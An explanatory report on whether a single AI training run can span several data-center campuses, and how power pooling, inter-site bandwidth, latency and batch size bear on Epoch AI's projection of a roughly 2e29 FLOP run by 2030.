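# Training one AI model across several data-center campuses, and what it adds to the compute feasible by 2030

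## What a compute ceiling is, and where the multi-site assumption enters it

A compute ceiling is the largest AI training run projected to be feasible by a given date. In a training run, thousands of specialized chips process text, images or other data and adjust a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. Researchers measure the size of a run by the total number of arithmetic operations its chips perform, each of which is one FLOP. FLOP/s, by contrast, is the rate at which a chip or cluster works. Because the counts are so large, they are usually written in shorthand, with 2e29 meaning a 2 followed by 29 zeros.

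People care about the ceiling because training runs have grown so fast. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. It put GPT-2 at around 2e21 FLOP and GPT-4 at around 2e25. Epoch asked whether that pace could continue to the end of the decade and concluded that runs of about 2e29 FLOP, another ten-thousandfold increase, would likely be feasible by 2030. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* described a run of 5e28 FLOP as 100 times larger than the one behind Grok 4, the largest until then. That puts Grok 4 near 5e26 FLOP, about 1/400 of what Epoch projected for 2030.

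The ceiling is an estimate of what is feasible, and Epoch AI left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that such a run would cost. The 2e29 FLOP figure is also where the historical trend leads: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8e25 FLOP, and growth of 4.1x a year for six years brings that to about 2e29. The finding is therefore that none of the supply limits Epoch examined would stop the trend before 2030. In a later report, *AI in 2030*, Epoch again judged continued growth feasible, but listed shortages of chips or energy among the credible reasons it might slow.

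### The four limits

In 2024, Epoch AI took four things a training run needs and estimated how large a run each would allow by 2030. The ranges are 80% intervals, so Epoch sees a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside them.

| Limit | What could run short | Largest run it allows by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity for data centers | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | AI chips, mainly because of packaging and memory | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
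| Data | Text, images and video to train on | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency | Time, since some steps must follow one another | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

The latency limit arises because a model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes some minimum time however many chips are used, so only so many batches fit into a run of a few months. This limit is well above the others. The estimate for data has the widest range, largely because nobody knows how far images and video can replace text. Epoch expected training to reach the power limit first and the chip limit second. Its middle estimate for chips was the equivalent of 100 million H100s (Nvidia's leading chip at the time), enough for 9e29 FLOP.

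Power is the only one of the four that depends heavily on where the chips are. Factories produce the same number of chips whether a developer installs them in one place or ten, and the stock of text on the web doesn't change either. But a campus can draw only as much electricity as its own power plant or the surrounding grid can deliver. A training run that has to fit on one campus is therefore limited by the power available at the best-supplied site in the country, while a run that can span several is limited by what one company can gather across the country, provided that the links between its sites can carry the traffic.

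Epoch AI estimated that one campus could have 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) by 2030, enough for a training run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. It estimated that several campuses across the United States could pool 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. Using several campuses would therefore double the low end of both ranges and raise the high end ninefold in power and nearly sevenfold in compute.

These two ranges do not enter the final estimate as equals. In its simulation Epoch first took the smaller of two numbers for a multi-site run, the size that the pooled power would allow and the size that the links would allow. It then compared the result with the one-campus run and kept the larger:

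power ceiling = max(one campus, min(pooled power, bandwidth))

Under this rule, the multi-site option can raise the ceiling but never lower it, since a developer with one very good site would use that site alone. The power row in the table therefore matches the multi-site range exactly. The figure of 2e29 for the feasible run in 2030 is already based on the multi-site assumption. On a logarithmic scale, it lies in the middle of the multi-site range but close to the top of the one-campus range.

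Both ranges also rest on plans and utility projections from 2024, and single sites have grown quickly since then. According to a June 2026 entry in *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's running list of its work, the highest computing capacity in any one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### From gigawatts to FLOP

Four quantities turn a power supply into a training run:

training compute (FLOP) = power (watts) × chip efficiency (FLOP/s per watt) × utilization × duration (seconds)

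Efficiency has to account for the power used by supporting equipment as well as the chip. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch AI counts about 1,700 watts per chip. It nearly doubles the rating to cover servers and networking, then adds a fifth for cooling and power distribution. Utilization is the share of the chips' peak rate that a run achieves in practice. A common assumption is 40%, because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

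A 5 GW campus would perform about 8e28 FLOP in a 100-day run with the chips Epoch expected by 2030. An H100 performs about 2e15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format that Epoch expected developers to adopt by then. At 1,700 watts per chip, that is about 1.2e12 FLOP/s per watt. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, which raises the figure to 4.7e12. The campus would therefore have a peak rate of about 2.4e22 FLOP/s and sustain 9.4e21 at 40% utilization. Multiplying the sustained rate by the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days gives the total of about 8e28 FLOP.

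Epoch's own figure for the same case is roughly 7e28, and a utilization of 35% would close the gap between the two figures. Both are below 2e29, which Epoch reaches with 5 GW only by extending the run to more than 300 days.

Duration matters as much as power in this formula, which is why the compute ranges are so much wider than the gigawatt ranges. Epoch let runs last from two to nine months. On the assumptions above, 1 GW for two months gives 1e28 FLOP, and 5 GW for nine months gives a little over 2e29. For several campuses, 2 GW for two months gives 2e28 and 45 GW for nine months gives 2e30. These results match or nearly match the ends of the published ranges, although Epoch got its ranges from a simulation and not by multiplying extremes.

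In that simulation, Epoch assumed that training runs tend to be longer when the power supply grows faster. It explained this by saying that developers short of power would train for longer, which seems to imply the opposite correlation. The assumption widens the compute range because it pairs plentiful power with long runs and scarce power with short ones.

The conversion also changes with the hardware. In its 2025 follow-up, Epoch AI considered a 10 GW run on Nvidia's GB200 chips, which were already on sale and come in racks of 72. A rack delivers 3.6e17 FLOP/s and draws about 196 kilowatts with all overheads, or 1.8e12 FLOP/s per watt. At 30% utilization, a 10 GW run would produce 5e28 FLOP in 100 days. Under the 2024 assumptions, the same 10 GW would produce 1.6e29 FLOP, more than three times as much. Most of the difference comes from the efficiency Epoch expected of 2030 chips, and the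 rest comes from utilization. Two projections given in gigawatts can therefore be compared only after adjusting for differences in chips, utilization and number of days.

### One training step, and why it can be split

During training, the chips repeat a short cycle many thousands or millions of times. The model processes a batch, which is a large sample of the training data. The chips use the model's errors to calculate the gradient, which is the direction and amount of change in each parameter that would have made the errors smaller. Then they update the parameters once and go on to the next batch.

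The gradient for a whole batch is just the average of the gradients for its parts, and nothing in that average depends on where each part was computed. Suppose two campuses each hold a full copy of the model and split a batch of B tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) into shares b₁ and b₂. Each works out the gradient for its own share, and the two combine them:

g = (b₁/B) × g₁ + (b₂/B) × g₂

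Both campuses then apply the same g to their copies, so the copies stay identical. The result is what a single site would have produced, apart from rounding. Engineers call this data parallelism, and it has long been a standard way to divide work among chips inside one building.

The campuses need not be the same size. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of one campus with 100,000 chips and another with 75,000. The second takes a batch about three-quarters as large as the first's, and the average is weighted to match. The largest batch that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its v3 model, 63 million tokens, would be split into 36 million at the first campus and 27 million at the second.

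Other ways of dividing a training run work poorly over long distances. In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single matrix multiplication and have to exchange results before the next one can start. Epoch AI counts eight rounds of exchange for every layer of the model in every batch, which is why engineers often keep this kind of splitting inside a single server. Data parallelism between sites needs one exchange per update. In Epoch AI's 10 GW scenario from 2025, the model is updated about every five seconds. The scenario uses data parallelism between sites and keeps the methods that communicate more often within each site.

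That exchange can slow training. Every site has to send and receive gradients for the entire model (an operation called an all-reduce), and in ordinary synchronous training no site can start the next batch until the exchange is finished. The wait grows with the size of the model and the length of the fiber. Epoch's scenario is a deliberately hard case because it treats the whole run as pretraining, the initial pass through a huge body of data. Epoch notes that in practice much of the compute would go to generating synthetic data and to reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. That work is easier to spread across sites.

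### Four distances under one name

"Multi-datacenter training" can mean training across two neighboring buildings or across a continent. Distance matters for the ceiling because each step up in distance adds delay and gives access to a different source of power. Light in fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, which sets the minimum delays below.

| Distance | Typical span | Minimum one-way delay | Power it opens up |
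|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings on a campus | Under 1 km | Under 5 microseconds | None beyond the campus supply |
| Campuses in a region | Under 100 km | Under 0.5 milliseconds | More sites, usually on the same regional grid |
| Regions of a country | Hundreds or thousands of km | 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km | Separate grids |
| The open internet | Anywhere | Varies with the route | Other people's spare machines |

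The cut-offs at 1 km and 100 km come from Patel and colleagues. The 100 km cut-off also fits the "regions" of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which are groups of data-center zones that all lie within 100 km of each other. So when a cloud company talks about training across regions, it means the third distance, but training across data centers could mean any of the first three.

Epoch AI cited Google's statement that it trained Gemini Ultra "across multiple data centers" as evidence that geographically distributed training works, but conceded that it did not know how close together those data centers were. The online notes *Multicluster training* quote Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud division, as referring to "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", which doesn't give a distance either. Three of the Google sites that Patel and colleagues describe in Iowa and Nebraska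 lie about 15 miles apart, with a fourth some 50 miles away, so all four would fit in one region. Epoch AI suspects that the later Gemini 2.5 was trained in two to four neighboring buildings. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was also trained in more than one data center, and note that those distances are not public either.

All of this is decent evidence for the first two distances but weak evidence for the third, which the 45 GW figure depends on. Epoch counts several buildings on one campus as a single site, so the first distance adds nothing to its one-campus range. Epoch also thought that runs fed by one local grid were unlikely to exceed 10 GW, which is close to its 2030 projection for all data centers in Northern Virginia, the country's largest hub, combined.

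Training over the open internet is a separate subject, although the terms overlap. Kryś and colleagues propose "distributed" for training that one organization coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for training on computers that a community contributes, with no one in charge. Epoch's 2025 article uses "decentralized" for the first kind. A company linking its own campuses would use dedicated fiber, while volunteers use home connections, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts typical home upload speeds at around 60 megabits per second. At that speed, plain data parallelism would need about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek v3. Volunteer projects avoid this delay by communicating much less, but the largest of them had used about 1,000 times less compute than the biggest frontier models, and Epoch does not expect them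 to catch up this decade.

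## How much power several campuses could pool

In 2024, Epoch AI based its range of 1 to 5 GW for a single campus on one signed contract and one press report. The contract allowed Amazon, which owned a data-center campus beside a 2.5 GW nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, to buy up to 960 megawatts (MW) of the plant's output, though two utilities were trying to limit it to the 300 MW it was already buying. According to the press report, Microsoft and OpenAI were tentatively planning a campus called Stargate for 2028, which might need as much as 5 GW by 2030.

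According to Epoch, at least 27 American power plants have a capacity above 2.5 GW, but long-term contracts probably commit much of their output to other customers, and the most recent plants above 3 GW took about five years to build. A campus of more than 3 GW would therefore have to draw on the grid. The best guide to what a local grid could carry was Northern Virginia, the country's largest data-center hub. In 2024, nearly 300 data centers there shared about 5 GW of peak capacity, so a single 5 GW campus would match the entire hub. Dominion, the area's main utility, expected its data-center load to quadruple in fifteen years, and Epoch used plans like this to project 10 GW for the area by 2030. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that sites for 1 GW existed but that one for 5 GW would be hard to find.

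The low end was therefore much better supported than the high end. Epoch was inconsistent about the low figure, though, and gave the range as 2 to 5 GW in some passages.

### Campus sizes in late 2026

The largest campus has since passed 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 MW in November 2026, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Epoch bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

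The figures count only IT power, which runs the computing hardware, while the 1 to 5 GW range also includes cooling and other overhead. To estimate total power, Epoch AI normally multiplies IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Amazon and by 1.4 for others, which gives about 1.2 GW for New Carlisle and about 1.3 GW for Colossus 2. On the same basis, New Carlisle had already reached 1 GW, the low end of the range for 2030, in March 2026, when Epoch AI estimated its IT power at 910 MW.

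Five campuses have the largest planned size among the projects in the tracker:

| Campus | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Amazon and Anthropic, New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate, New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| xAI Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

With overhead, Fairwater would come to about 2.7 GW, so none of the five is close to 5 GW. In 2025, Epoch AI cited a statement by the developer Crusoe that its 1.8 GW site in Wyoming, then under construction, could grow to 10 GW, but a design with room for 10 GW doesn't guarantee a contract to supply it. Stargate is now a program with seven US sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a list of dated findings, the program is projected to exceed 9 GW by 2029 and had 0.3 GW operating in April 2026. So the plan behind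 the 5 GW figure is no longer evidence for a single campus of that size. It now shows one developer gathering gigawatts across several sites, although it doesn't commit OpenAI to training one model across all of them.

Whether a single campus can still reach 5 GW by 2030 depends on the pace of growth after 2028. Since mid-2024, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI. Projects already under way would raise it more slowly, from 1,037 MW in October 2026 to 2,263 MW in May 2028, doubling about every 17 months. At that rate, the largest site would have about 5 GW of IT power at the start of 2030 and about 8 GW at the end. The tracker only includes projects on which construction has begun, so it may miss campuses that will open in 2029 or 2030. The top of the 2024 range is therefore plausible, but the tracker has no project of that size.

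The tracker's site sizes may also slightly overstate the power one campus could put toward training a single model. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they have the same owner or operator and are close together, with 10 km as a rule of thumb, whether or not they share a network. Some of these sites could need a few kilometers of fiber before they could train one model.

### From 40 GW of data centers to 8 GW for one run

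For several campuses, Epoch AI started from all US data centers and worked down to the part that one company could use for one training run:

pooled power = (all data centers − non-AI data centers) × largest company's share × share for one run

All American data centers together drew a little over 20 GW on average in the early 2020s. Utilities and other experts told Epoch that average use was 40 to 60% of the rated maximum. Dividing 20 GW by those percentages gives 33 to 50 GW of capacity, and Epoch settled on 40 GW. It then assumed growth of 15% a year for six years, which gives about 90 GW in 2030. Goldman Sachs expected the same growth rate for data-center electricity use, while Dominion was planning for 10 to 15%.

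About 37 of the 40 GW of data-center power went to websites, cloud storage and other ordinary computing, and about 3 GW went to AI. If the power used for ordinary computing grew 8% a year, it would reach about 60 GW by 2030, leaving 30 GW for AI.

Epoch guessed that the company with the most AI capacity would have 33% of the 30 GW total and could give 80% of its share to a single training run. That is 26% of the total, or about 8 GW.

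The published range of 2 to 45 GW is wide mainly because AI gets the capacity left after other uses are subtracted. Epoch considered growth in total capacity of 10 to 30% a year achievable. The total would reach 71 GW at 10% growth, leaving 11 GW for AI, and 193 GW at 30%, leaving 133 GW. With the 26% share, one run could have about 3 GW in the first case and 35 GW in the second. Using Epoch's range of 16 to 40% for the combined share widens the result to about 2 to 53 GW. The published upper end is lower, at 45 GW, because the simulation rarely combines all the most favorable values.

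The power left for AI is just as sensitive to how fast non-AI data centers grow. Forecasts of that growth centered around 8 to 11% a year, and Epoch used 8%. At 11%, non-AI data centers would take 69 GW and leave 21 GW for AI, and the power that campuses could pool would fall from 8 GW to between 5 and 6 GW.

### Is 30 GW for AI still the right number?

Later studies counted AI capacity directly and arrived at higher figures. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, prepared the white paper *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) with Epoch. The paper projected US AI capacity in four ways, all of which start from 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025 and assume that half of the world's capacity will be in the United States.

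| Basis of the projection | Growth per year | US AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent growth in installed AI chips, adjusted for efficiency | 64% | 60 GW |
| Fast growth in chip production | 70% | 70 GW |
| Data-center spending keeps growing as in 2025 | 40% | 50 GW |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast of spending | 5% | 30 GW |

Only the most cautious of the four projections matches the 30 GW from 2024. EPRI warned that these projections are not robust evidence, because most of them depend on investment continuing to grow very quickly until the end of the decade.

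The starting point now looks too low as well. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated worldwide AI capacity at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, three times the white paper's figure for that year. If half of that was in the United States, American capacity would have to grow only 15% a year to go from 15 GW to 30 GW by the end of 2030. The American share may be higher. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in a dataset of AI supercomputers that Epoch AI analyzed, although such datasets probably miss many systems in China.

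Spending supports the same conclusion. EPRI estimated that $371 billion of AI investment would buy about 10 GW. In *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, an analysis for the energy research firm BloombergNEF, Arnold (2026) expects the 14 largest listed data-center operators to invest close to $750 billion this year and counts more than 23 GW of data-center capacity under construction worldwide. At EPRI's rate, $750 billion would buy about 20 GW if all of it went to AI, though some of it will go elsewhere. Even so, 30 GW in the United States by 2030 is now a pessimistic assumption, and 50 GW or more seems a better central guess.

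Forecasts for all US data centers are less helpful because they vary widely. Those collected by EPRI range from about 70 GW in 2030 (EPRI's own projection, from May 2024) to as much as 132 GW in 2028 (Berkeley Lab). If ordinary computing takes 60 GW, that leaves between 10 GW and 72 GW for AI.

### The largest company's share

Epoch AI based the 33% on chips because it had better data on them than on power, and it assumed that a company's share of one would be about the same as its share of the other. It estimated that Google, probably the largest holder, had the equivalent of 0.4 to 1.4 million H100s at the beginning of 2024, out of 1.5 to 3.5 million worldwide. From this it put Google's share at 33%, with a range of 20 to 50%. Applying that share to American power assumes that Google keeps about the same proportion of its chips in the United States as everyone else does.

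*Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a lower figure. It estimated that the leading American company had 10 to 15% of world compute and that this might rise to 15 to 20% in 2026 and 2027. The gap narrows when both figures are expressed as shares of US capacity. If half the world's capacity is in the United States, a company with 15 to 20% of the world total, all of it located there, has 30 to 40% of US capacity. If the US share is three-quarters, the company has 20 to 27%. So 33% is defensible for US power but may be somewhat high.

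Owning chips is also different from being able to train on them. The tracker's site records list owners and users separately, and the two often differ. Epoch AI lists Amazon as the owner of New Carlisle and Anthropic as its user, and lists Colossus 2 as shared between xAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. A cloud company with a third of the country's AI power may have rented out much of it, while a developer that owns few sites could in principle combine several rented from different owners.

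The same records show that some companies would gain much more from pooling than others. By February 2026 they included twelve Google sites in the United States, with a total of about 1.9 GW of IT power based on the latest reading for each. That is more than five times the 339 MW at the largest site, in New Albany, Ohio. Pooling just the three sites in or near Columbus, Ohio, would have provided 692 MW, twice as much as the largest site. xAI would gain less, because adding the 340 MW of Colossus 1 to Colossus 2 would raise the power available at Colossus 2 alone by only about a third.

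With overhead, Google's 1.9 GW comes to about 2.2 GW, slightly above the low end of the range for 2030. The true total is probably higher, since the tracker covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But these sites also run Google's products and serve its cloud customers, so Google could not have used all of that power to train one model.

### The share that goes to one run

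Epoch AI derived its 80% figure from a rule of thumb that a developer should use about as much computing to run its models for users (inference) as to train them. If the computing used for training grows fourfold each year, then in 2030 the company serves its 2029 models, which takes as much computing as training them did, and trains its 2030 models with four times that amount. Training therefore takes four-fifths of the total, or 80%.

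The calculation leaves out experiments, the many smaller runs in which researchers test ideas, and treats all training as a single run. In 2025, Epoch AI described AI power use as split between training, experiments and inference, with about a third going to each. EPRI also said that OpenAI and Google had reported using similar amounts of power for training and inference in recent years. An older breakdown from Facebook was 20% training, 10% experiments and 70% inference, but it may predate the company's largest language models.

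One defense of the 80% estimate is that it concerns a single company when it starts its largest run, while the averages describe a whole industry over time. Epoch expected companies to use new capacity for training first and inference later. That works well for a new campus, which has no users to serve yet, but less well for a pool of all a company's sites across the country, because many of the older ones will already be busy with inference. The 80% therefore suits the one-campus case better than the multi-site case for which Epoch used it.

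The corrections have opposite effects. With 50 GW of American AI capacity and the original shares, one run could have 13 GW. If the company instead has a third of that capacity and the run gets a third of the company's share, the run could have between 5 and 6 GW. The central estimate of 8 GW lies between these results, although two of its three inputs now look wrong.

### Spare capacity at 23 gas plants

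In October 2025, Epoch AI instead looked for existing generating capacity that sits idle most of the time. It listed large gas-fired plants, used 2024 records to calculate what fraction of its possible output each had produced, and counted the rest as spare. It then chose 23 plants in the eastern half of the country, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare, for a total of 10 GW.

The plants are in nine states, from Wisconsin and Illinois to New Jersey and Georgia. Pennsylvania and Illinois have nearly half of the spare capacity. The Rock Springs plant in Maryland has the most, about 780 MW. It ran at 2% of its capacity over the year because it only starts up when local demand peaks. Only six of the 23 plants have more than 500 MW to spare, but a few are close together. By Epoch's coordinates, the Sayreville and Red Oak plants in New Jersey are about a kilometer apart. Together they have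 nearly 900 MW to spare, so a data center beside them could be larger than one at Rock Springs.

Epoch used these plants' spare output as a proxy for how much power might be available nearby, without claiming that the plants would sell it. That output is an annual average, so it may not be available at the hours a data center needs it. A 600 MW plant that runs at full power for twelve hours a day and stands idle for the other twelve counts as having 300 MW to spare, but it has none to spare while it is running. A plant like Rock Springs is idle for most of the year, but the grid relies on it for the few hours when everything else is already running, and a data center that never switches off would need the same electricity then.

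A developer also needs a grid connection to use a plant's spare output. Epoch noted that requests to connect 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, and every site on its list is above that threshold. At that rate, a developer that applied in late 2026 would wait until 2031 unless it found a faster way to connect.

The conflict at peak hours is easier to resolve if data center operators are willing to cut back their power use. Epoch cited an estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025) that the existing grid could serve 76 GW of new load if the new customers reduced their use for about 22 hours a year, or 0.25% of the time. The 10 GW network would need less than a seventh of that capacity. The estimate covers the grid as a whole, so a particular site might still be unable to connect.

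A run spread over many sites could tolerate such cuts fairly well. If one 400 MW site in a 10 GW network had to stop, the others could take over its share of each batch, and the run would lose about 4% of its speed until the site came back. On a single 10 GW campus, a cut of the whole load would stop training. Developers would still pay for idle chips, but for less than a day a year in total.

Neither route counts power plants that companies might build specifically for AI. Epoch AI deliberately based its 2024 estimate only on what utilities and analysts already expected. It noted that the United States added a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, or about 25 GW a year, and that a gas plant takes less than two years to build. But transmission lines take about ten years, and new plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Some developers avoid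 the wait by generating their own electricity. The first stage of the original Colossus ran partly on such power, but in 2025 Epoch knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power.

### How much the largest run would need

The run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 6 GW, according to Epoch AI's 2024 figures. Epoch started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with 27 MW of installed power. The 2030 run would use about 5,000 times as much compute. Better chips and 8-bit arithmetic would cut the power needed to an eighth, and Epoch expected the run to last three times as long. Power would therefore rise only about 200-fold.

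Two later projections extrapolate from past trends in power. Epoch AI found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year, a trend that would bring the largest to 9 GW in 2030. EPRI projected 4 to 16 GW for the largest training run. It started from runs of around 100 MW in early 2025 and assumed that training compute would keep growing 4.2-fold a year, efficiency would improve by 33 to 52% a year, and runs would get 10 to 20% longer each year. Dividing the growth in compute by the other two rates gives growth in power demand of about 2.6-fold a year. The slower historical rate of 2.2-fold a year gives roughly the low end of 4 GW.

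A 5 GW campus could therefore supply the largest run only if that run's power demand were near the bottom of EPRI's range. The central pool of 8 GW would cover the 2e29 FLOP run and fall just short of the 9 GW projection. A 16 GW run would need twice the central pool, but still much less than the 45 GW at the top of the multi-site range. Both demand projections extrapolate from developers' past demand and do not account for limits on supply. EPRI said it was unclear whether 10 GW runs would be feasible by 2030, even with several sites.

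Developers may also not need to pool campuses until late in the decade. EPRI expected the largest runs to draw 1 to 2 GW each by 2028, and Fairwater should have about 2.7 GW by the middle of that year. If both forecasts hold, a developer with access to one of the largest campuses won't need power from a second one until 2029 or 2030. Companies whose capacity is spread over many smaller sites, as Google's was in early 2026, would have reason to combine them sooner.

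## What bandwidth and distance allow when every step is synchronized

Pooled power helps a training run only if the links between campuses can keep up with the chips. Bandwidth determines how fast a site can send its gradient, and distance determines how long the signal takes to travel. Epoch AI concluded in both 2024 and 2025 that neither was likely to stop a large run, but it used quite different assumptions each time. Whether the links can keep up depends heavily on how large a batch can be.

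### How sites combine their gradients

Engineers often arrange the sites in a ring, in which each site sends data only to the next one. Suppose sites A, B and C have each computed a gradient for their own share of a batch. Each cuts its gradient into the same three pieces, and the exchange then takes four rounds:

| Round | A sends to B | B sends to C | C sends to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Piece 1 from A | Piece 2 from B | Piece 3 from C |
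| 2 | Piece 3, sum of C and A | Piece 1, sum of A and B | Piece 2, sum of B and C |
| 3 | Piece 2, complete | Piece 3, complete | Piece 1, complete |
| 4 | Piece 1, complete | Piece 2, complete | Piece 3, complete |

In the first two rounds, each site adds its own numbers to the numbers it receives. After round 2, A has the complete sum for piece 2, B for piece 3 and C for piece 1. In the last two rounds, the sites pass these sums along until every site has all three. This procedure is called a ring all-reduce.

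With three sites, each link carries a third of the gradient four times, for a total of one and a third gradients. With M sites there are 2(M − 1) rounds, and each link carries 1/M of the gradient per round. The total is 1.9 gradients for 23 sites and never reaches 2, so adding sites barely increases the load on any one link. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) proved in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that machines exchanging partial sums in this way need at least this much traffic. Network equipment that does the adding itself can roughly halve it.

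Each piece also travels almost twice around the ring, so a longer ring takes more time. Epoch AI combined the two effects in its 2024 formula:

time per synchronization (seconds) = 2 × N × 8 / F + 2 × t

Here N is the number of parameters, 8 is the number of bits per parameter, F is the bandwidth between neighboring sites in bits per second, and t is the time a signal takes to travel once around the ring.

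### The largest run a link can carry

Epoch's example used a single network switch, the Marvell Teralynx 10, which has 128 ports of 400 gigabits per second, for a total bandwidth of 51.2 Tbps. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, each link would need about 5 seconds to carry the 256 terabits required per update. Travel time adds 0.11 seconds, even on a ring that spans the country.

A 300-day run allows about 5.2 million such exchanges. Epoch assumed batches of 60 million tokens, a size GPT-4's training had reportedly reached, so the model would train on about 310 trillion tokens. That is close to the Chinchilla rule (Hoffmann et al., 2022), which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the run comes to 3e28 FLOP.

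A larger model could not be trained in the same 300 days. At 32 trillion parameters, each exchange would take twice as long and the model would need twice as many tokens, so training would take more than three years.

The same reasoning gives a general bound. If the travel time is small enough to ignore, one synchronization takes 16N/F seconds, and the rest follows from the duration T in seconds and the batch size B in tokens:

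updates = T × F / (16 × N)

tokens = B × T × F / (16 × N)

compute = 6 × N × tokens = 0.375 × T × B × F

The number of parameters cancels out of the bound in FLOP, so the bound is the same for a smaller model trained on more data. The Chinchilla rule only determines which model would use the link fully (16 trillion parameters in the example). The bound is proportional to training duration, batch size and bandwidth. For 300 days and 60 million tokens per batch, each petabit per second of bandwidth allows about 6e29 FLOP.

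This bound is generous because it assumes communication can take up the entire 300-day run. The chips also have to compute during those days, so the bound holds only if all their computing overlaps with communication. Some overlap is possible because chips compute the gradient one layer at a time, starting from the model's last layer, and can send finished layers while they work on the others. But the first layer's gradient is ready last, and the next batch needs that layer first, so some waiting always remains. If developers limited communication to 5% of the time, with no overlap, the 51.2 Tbps switch would support 1.5e27 FLOP instead of 3e28.

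Sites can have many switches. Epoch AI judged from B4, Google's network between its data centers, that 8 to 32 switches per pair of sites should be achievable. Bandwidth per switch had been growing 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year, which would bring it to between 380 and 850 Tbps by 2030. Epoch therefore estimated 4 to 20 Pbps between neighboring sites, enough for training runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP, and concluded that bandwidth was unlikely to be a major constraint compared with power.

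The low end of Epoch's range matches the formula's result for 4 Pbps and a two-month run, including the 0.11 seconds of travel time. For 20 Pbps and nine months, the formula gives about 7e30, so reaching the high end seems to require batches well above 60 million tokens.

Whether bandwidth matters less than power depends on how much communication can overlap with computation. If communication could take only 5% of the run, the range that bandwidth allows would fall to between 1.5e28 and 1e30 FLOP, and lower after allowing for travel time. Epoch's range for pooled power was 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, so bandwidth would then be at least as tight a limit as power unless batches could be larger.

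### What distance does on its own

To isolate the effect of distance, Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km loop of fiber connecting all the main data-center hubs in the United States, which it called a high-end estimate. Light travels around the loop in 55 milliseconds. Each synchronization takes two laps, or 110 milliseconds, however much bandwidth the developer installs. This limits a 300-day run to 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, that is about 1.4e16 tokens, enough to train a model with 700 trillion parameters using about 6e31 FLOP. Epoch concluded that other constraints would probably limit training runs before delay did.

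A run of that size would spend all its time waiting for signals to travel around the country. Limiting the wait to 5% of the run has a much greater effect here than it had on bandwidth. It would cut the number of updates by a factor of 20, which would reduce both the number of tokens and the size of the model that can use them by the same factor. The limit on training compute would fall 400-fold, to 1.5e29 FLOP, a little below the 2e29 that Epoch considers feasible by 2030.

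But slightly exceeding 5% would not make a run infeasible. Under the same assumptions, including Epoch's longest ring and 2024 batch size, a run of 2e29 FLOP over 300 days would have an update every 1.9 seconds. The 110 milliseconds would add about 6%, or 17 days.

### How large a batch can be

All these limits rise with the batch size, because larger batches mean fewer updates for the same amount of data. But enlarging the batch helps only up to a point. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the training data, and a small batch gives a noisy estimate. Doubling a small batch improves the estimate enough to halve the number of updates the model needs. Once the batch is large enough to estimate the gradient quite precisely, the computation on additional tokens is mostly redundant.

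The critical batch size marks the transition. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, a study by researchers at the chip company Cerebras, defined it through a formula for the tokens D that a model needs to reach a given quality:

D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

D_min is the number of tokens the model would need with very small batches. At the critical batch size, training takes twice D_min tokens and twice the minimum number of updates. At ten times the critical batch size, it would take 1.1 times the minimum number of updates but 11 times D_min tokens.

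To measure the critical batch size, Bergsma and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data at each of several batch sizes. They fitted a curve for each batch size to estimate how many tokens it would need to reach the same quality, then fitted the formula to those estimates. They found that the critical batch size doesn't depend on model size and grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens, with a fitted exponent of 0.462. Zhang and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.47 in 2024 with a different training setup, which makes the growth rate more credible.

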